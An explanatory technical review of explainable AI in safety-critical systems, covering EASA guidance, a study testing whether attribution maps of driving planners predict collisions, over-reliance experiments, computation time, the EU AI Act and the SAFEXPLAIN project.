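EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The agency wants explanations used during development to clarify how inputs lead to outputs, reveal bias left in the model and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour. Attribution is least suited to showing the absence of unintended behaviour, because an attribution map can point to one suspicious input but can't rule out others.

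Suppose an attribution map for a bearing monitor highlights the clock that a thermal camera prints in the corner of each image. If the engineers recorded all the failing bearings on one afternoon, the model may have learned to use the time to predict failure. To check, they could cover the clock in the test images and, in a separate test, cover an equally large patch of background. If accuracy falls from 95% to 70% with the clock covered but only to 94% with the background patch covered, the model probably depends on the clock. Swapping the clocks between images of healthy and failing bearings would be a better test, because the altered images still look normal. If the predictions follow the clock, the engineers should remove it from the training images and retrain the model.

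Such checks are necessary because an explanation can identify the wrong input, as Kang's gate may have done, or fail to identify the right one, as IG did with the ankle magnetometer in the wearable study. Engineers should therefore test the model with each sensor removed in turn, even if the maps look fine.

Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, applied SHAP, IG and several other methods to three factory tasks: classifying photographs of metal castings, locating defects on metal surfaces and detecting unusual machine sounds. They report that the explanations match physically meaningful defects and faults, but they developed no quantitative measure, so the match shows only that the explanations are plausible.

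### Can a map warn of a bad plan?

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested whether the shape of an attribution map can show that a planned path is dangerous. They used BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three published driving models that turn images from six cameras into a path. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the six images into small patches of similar colour and put all the patches into one pool, so that a patch from the rear camera competes with one from the front.
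2. Merge neighbouring patches into groups, and repeatedly add the group that most improves the explanation.
3. Rank the patches within each group in the same way. A patch's attribution is the improvement it brings when added.

The quality of a set of patches $S$ is

$$F(S)=-\lambda_{\text{suf}}\,\|\hat y(S)-\hat y\|_2+\lambda_{\text{nec}}\,\|\hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\|_2$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original path, $\hat y(S)$ is the path when the model receives only the patches in $S$, and $\hat y(V\setminus S)$ is the path when it receives only the other patches. A set scores high if keeping it alone changes the path little and removing it changes the path a lot. The two weights $\lambda$ set how much each change counts. With both weights at 1, if keeping only $S$ moves the path by 0.5 m and removing $S$ moves it by 3 m, the score is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$.

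Yang and colleagues reduce each map to three numbers. Entropy measures how widely the attribution is spread over the pixels, and is zero if a single pixel has all of it. Spatial variance measures how far it is spread within each camera's image. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally it is divided among the six cameras, from 0 if all have equal amounts to 0.83 if one has all of it. Yang and colleagues expected a path to be riskier if it depends on one small region or one camera, since dirt or a parked van could hide that evidence.

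A planner can also produce a concentrated map when it is handling a scene well. If a child runs into the road, a good planner should base its path mostly on the child, so the map may be concentrated because the scene is dangerous.

### How well the warning worked

For each planner, the researchers fitted simple statistical models that predict risk from the three numbers. They measured risk both as the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and as whether the car would overlap an obstacle's recorded position if it followed the plan. They fitted the models on 80% of the nuScenes validation scenes, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

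As a comparison, they also predicted risk from the number of visible objects and the way these were spread within and between the cameras. The table shows the AUC for collisions in scenes that the statistical models had not seen, where 0.5 is chance:

| Information used | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of objects | 0.605 | 0.552 | 0.599 |
| Attribution | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
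| Both | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.799 |

The attribution maps clearly contain information about collisions that a count of objects doesn't. Their link with path error was weaker, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.34. The most informative measure was entropy for BridgeAD and UniAD but spatial variance for GenAD, so a new planner would probably need its own calibration.

We can turn the results for path error into alarms. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 are in the worst tenth, and the outcome depends on how many plans the system flags:

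| Plans flagged | Bad plans found | False alarms | Bad plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17–22 | 28–33 | 78–83 |
| 100 | 40–42 | 58–60 | 58–60 |
| 200 | 61–64 | 136–139 | 36–39 |

Among 100 plans the system flags, about four times as many are bad as among 100 chosen at random. But about six in ten alarms are false, and the system misses about six in ten of the bad plans. If a car planned twice a second and the system flagged a tenth of its plans, the driver would get an average of 720 alarms an hour, more than 400 of them false, and would soon stop paying attention to them.

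A "bad" plan in this table isn't necessarily dangerous either. Even an excellent planner has a worst tenth, and a path two metres from the human driver's may be just as safe.

Collisions are a better measure of danger, but they are rare, so a larger share of warnings are false alarms. Suppose 1% of plans lead to a collision and the warning has an AUC of 0.77. If the scores for colliding and harmless plans follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 50 of the 100 collisions in 10,000 plans also flags about 1,470 harmless plans, or about 29 false alarms for each correct warning.

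### What the warning has to beat

The comparison with object layout helps show that the maps reflect more than the number of cars. Yang and colleagues report that the result also holds in comparisons with ten other descriptions of the scene, including the car's own motion. They left out the length and curvature of the planned path because these are closely related to path error.

That is reasonable if the aim is to show that attribution contains independent information. For a warning system, though, a close relation to the error is an advantage. The planner has already computed the path, so measuring its length and curvature takes almost no extra computation. If these measurements predict errors as well as the attribution maps do, an engineer has no reason to compute the maps for this purpose. The study doesn't settle whether they do.

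A warning can also work when the map behind it is unfaithful. RISE, an older method that masks random parts of the images, did worse than the new method on insertion and deletion tests for all three planners. Its maps still gave AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for collisions, though the test used the same scenes for fitting and evaluation. EAGLE, a slower search, usually did better than the new method on insertion and deletion, but the researchers compared the new method's risk signal only with that of RISE. So we don't know whether more faithful maps give better warnings. The insertion and deletion tests also favour the new method and EAGLE, because both search for regions that are sufficient and necessary under the same masking.

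The signal may be more useful for sorting recordings than for warning a driver. A company with millions of recorded plans could send the flagged ones to its engineers first. If a human drove the car, the company could compare the plan with the driver's path instead. A driverless car has no such path, so a signal that needs only the model and its images could help there. The signal would still need testing on driverless recordings, because the study used a fixed set of human drives in which the planners never controlled the car.

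### Do people decide better with an explanation?

Clinicians rated heat maps and raters chose between written explanations, but neither result shows whether anyone made a better decision. Ahangar and colleagues discuss the danger of trusting AI too much, but they don't test operators' trust in their study.

To measure the effect on decisions, researchers could randomly assign operators to receive an alarm with or without an explanation, and include alarms that are wrong. They would need to report correct and false alarms separately. Suppose nurses in each group judge 100 alarms, of which 80 are correct and 20 are false:

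| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms followed | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| False alarms followed | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 82 |

With the explanation, accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, which a paper could report as a benefit, but the nurses also follow 80% of the false alarms instead of 50%. Following a system when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Whether the explanation improves safety depends on what the staff do after a false alarm, because an unnecessary visit to the bedside takes a few minutes, while an unnecessary drug could harm the patient.

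The experiment should also have a third group that receives a convincing explanation taken from another patient. If this group does as well as the group given real explanations, the benefit doesn't come from the explanations' content. Researchers should also record decision times, since a nurse who spends an extra minute reading a map may reach the bedside a minute later.

Raising trust is the wrong goal for such an experiment because, as EASA points out, an explanation that reveals a malfunction won't increase the user's trust. EASA also notes that a long explanation may improve understanding but takes more effort to absorb, while a very short one may leave the user confused. It suggests that a novice may need more detail than an expert, and that everyone needs less in an emergency. These principles are sensible, but a company would still need an experiment to find out how much detail its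 own operators can use.

### Braking, bedside alarms and accident inquiries

Many explanations take too long to compute to inform a real-time safety decision, however good they are. Yang and colleagues' method took 174 seconds to explain each plan from GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 for UniAD. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 2.4 km before even the fastest of these explanations was ready. Yang and colleagues say the method can't yet support real-time monitoring, and suggest faster methods based on gradients.

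IG would be faster but probably still too slow for braking. Suppose a planner takes 0.05 seconds to run and a gradient calculation takes three times as long. IG with 50 steps then takes 7.5 seconds if the computer runs them one after another, and the car travels about 100 metres in that time. Running the steps in parallel would help, but somebody would still have to look at the map, understand it and react, a delay that a separate automatic braking program avoids.

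Conditional attribution took 22 seconds per explanation, which is fast enough for a bedside alarm that updates every five minutes. But one computer explaining every update for 20 patients would need more than seven minutes per round and would fall behind. It could keep up by explaining only the alarms, which the nurse needs to understand first.

Computing time hardly matters in an accident inquiry. A car that plans twice a second makes 60 plans in the last 30 seconds before a crash, and explaining all of them at UniAD's rate would take about 21 hours. A more likely obstacle is that the car did not save its inputs.

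EASA makes a similar distinction between these situations. It states that a user in a time-critical situation neither needs nor benefits from a real-time explanation. The explanation can come afterwards, or beforehand through training on how the system usually behaves. For accident inquiries, EASA calls for enough recorded data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and for a crashworthy memory if the system is on an aircraft.

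### What EASA expects of an explanation

Issue 02 of an EASA concept paper gives guidance on AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. The guidance is not yet definitive, but its objectives show what a regulator may eventually want from the applicant, the company seeking approval.

Under objective EXP-03, the applicant chooses and documents the explanation methods. The paper mentions saliency maps and local approximations as examples, mainly for image networks, and says better practices are expected to emerge from research. It doesn't require SHAP, IG or any other particular method.

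Other objectives require explanations to be clear, relevant, suitably detailed and available at the right time. An explanation is relevant if it lets the user judge whether the decision was appropriate. One suggestion is to show the weight of each factor in the decision, which is roughly what attribution provides. If those weights are wrong, showing them clearly makes users more likely to believe them.

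Objective EXP-17 comes closest to faithfulness. It requires the applicant to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". The paper suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not this one, for which it sets no test, score or minimum level. Under this wording, one applicant could claim to have met the objective with a deletion test with random controls, and another with approval from a panel of pilots.

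The paper is more specific about warnings, calling for the system to report its confidence in each output and to monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within the range for which the applicant designed it. These measures may suit real-time warnings better than attribution because they can be much faster. They also need testing, since a network can report high confidence in a wrong output.

EASA has since moved towards formal rules. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal. On 3 June 2026, the agency released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says this version adds advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. In Issue 02, the agency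 had already noted that a fully autonomous system has no user who needs an explanation during operation, although engineers and investigators still do.

In EASA's 2026 account, an AI-based tool should go through a qualification process that matches the risk if an organisation relies on its output for a safety-related task without checking it independently. Qualification may be unnecessary if the organisation fully verifies the output by other means. This principle could also apply to explanations. An attribution map that only suggests where to run a removal test would then need less proof than one that an applicant presents as evidence of safety.

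### The EU AI Act and road vehicles

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not name an explanation method or set a required level of faithfulness. Its wording is looser than the claim by Ahangar and colleagues that the Act mandates explainability and traceability for high-risk industrial systems.

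Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, except those for critical infrastructure. It doesn't cover a system that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so a passenger couldn't use it to demand an explanation of a car's braking. In most cases, neither could a patient after a medical device failed to raise an alarm. Article 86 also doesn't specify an explanation method or a test of faithfulness.

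The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed by use and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Aviation has a separate regulatory process, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Article 13. The Act also leaves the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law.

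Carmakers have a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which covers the risk that a vehicle behaves dangerously because of errors or poor outputs from its AI. The quality of an explanation is a different subject, because an explanation can be true or false whether the car brakes correctly or crashes.

### SAFEXPLAIN

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its electronics and software working correctly or failing in a harmless way. Developers normally write down each safety requirement and link it to the code and tests that fulfil it. They can't do this in the usual way for a neural network, because it has no line of code for "stop for pedestrians". CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an official report on the SAFEXPLAIN project, notes that functional safety standards don't fit the way developers build machine-learning software, although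 such software is subject to the same safety requirements.

The European Union funded SAFEXPLAIN to work on this problem for cars, trains and satellites. The project ran from October 2022 to September 2025, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *SAFEXPLAIN*. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* describes the project's approach as explainability by design, meaning that developers use explanation methods throughout a model's life cycle instead of adding them at the end. CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems* lists explaining whether a prediction can be trusted as one of the project's aims.

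The project also designed safety patterns, which are reusable arrangements of components around a network. For example, a simple program could brake whenever the radar shows an obstacle too close, whatever path the network has planned. A more critical task might need two different networks and a rule for when their outputs differ. *Safexplain* (2023) describes patterns for different levels of criticality and fault tolerance, along with software libraries that meet safety requirements and computers with more predictable timing. A braking command that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one, and an attribution method that shares a processor with the planner could cause such a delay.

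insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reports that the project demonstrated its open software platform in July 2025. A demonstration can show that the components work together, but the evidence an explanation needs depends on its place in the pattern. If the radar program brakes independently, a wrong explanation may waste an engineer's time but won't stop the car from braking. If a component uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the network, its errors can cause a crash, so the developers would have to measure how often it raises a false alarm and how often it misses a dangerous plan.
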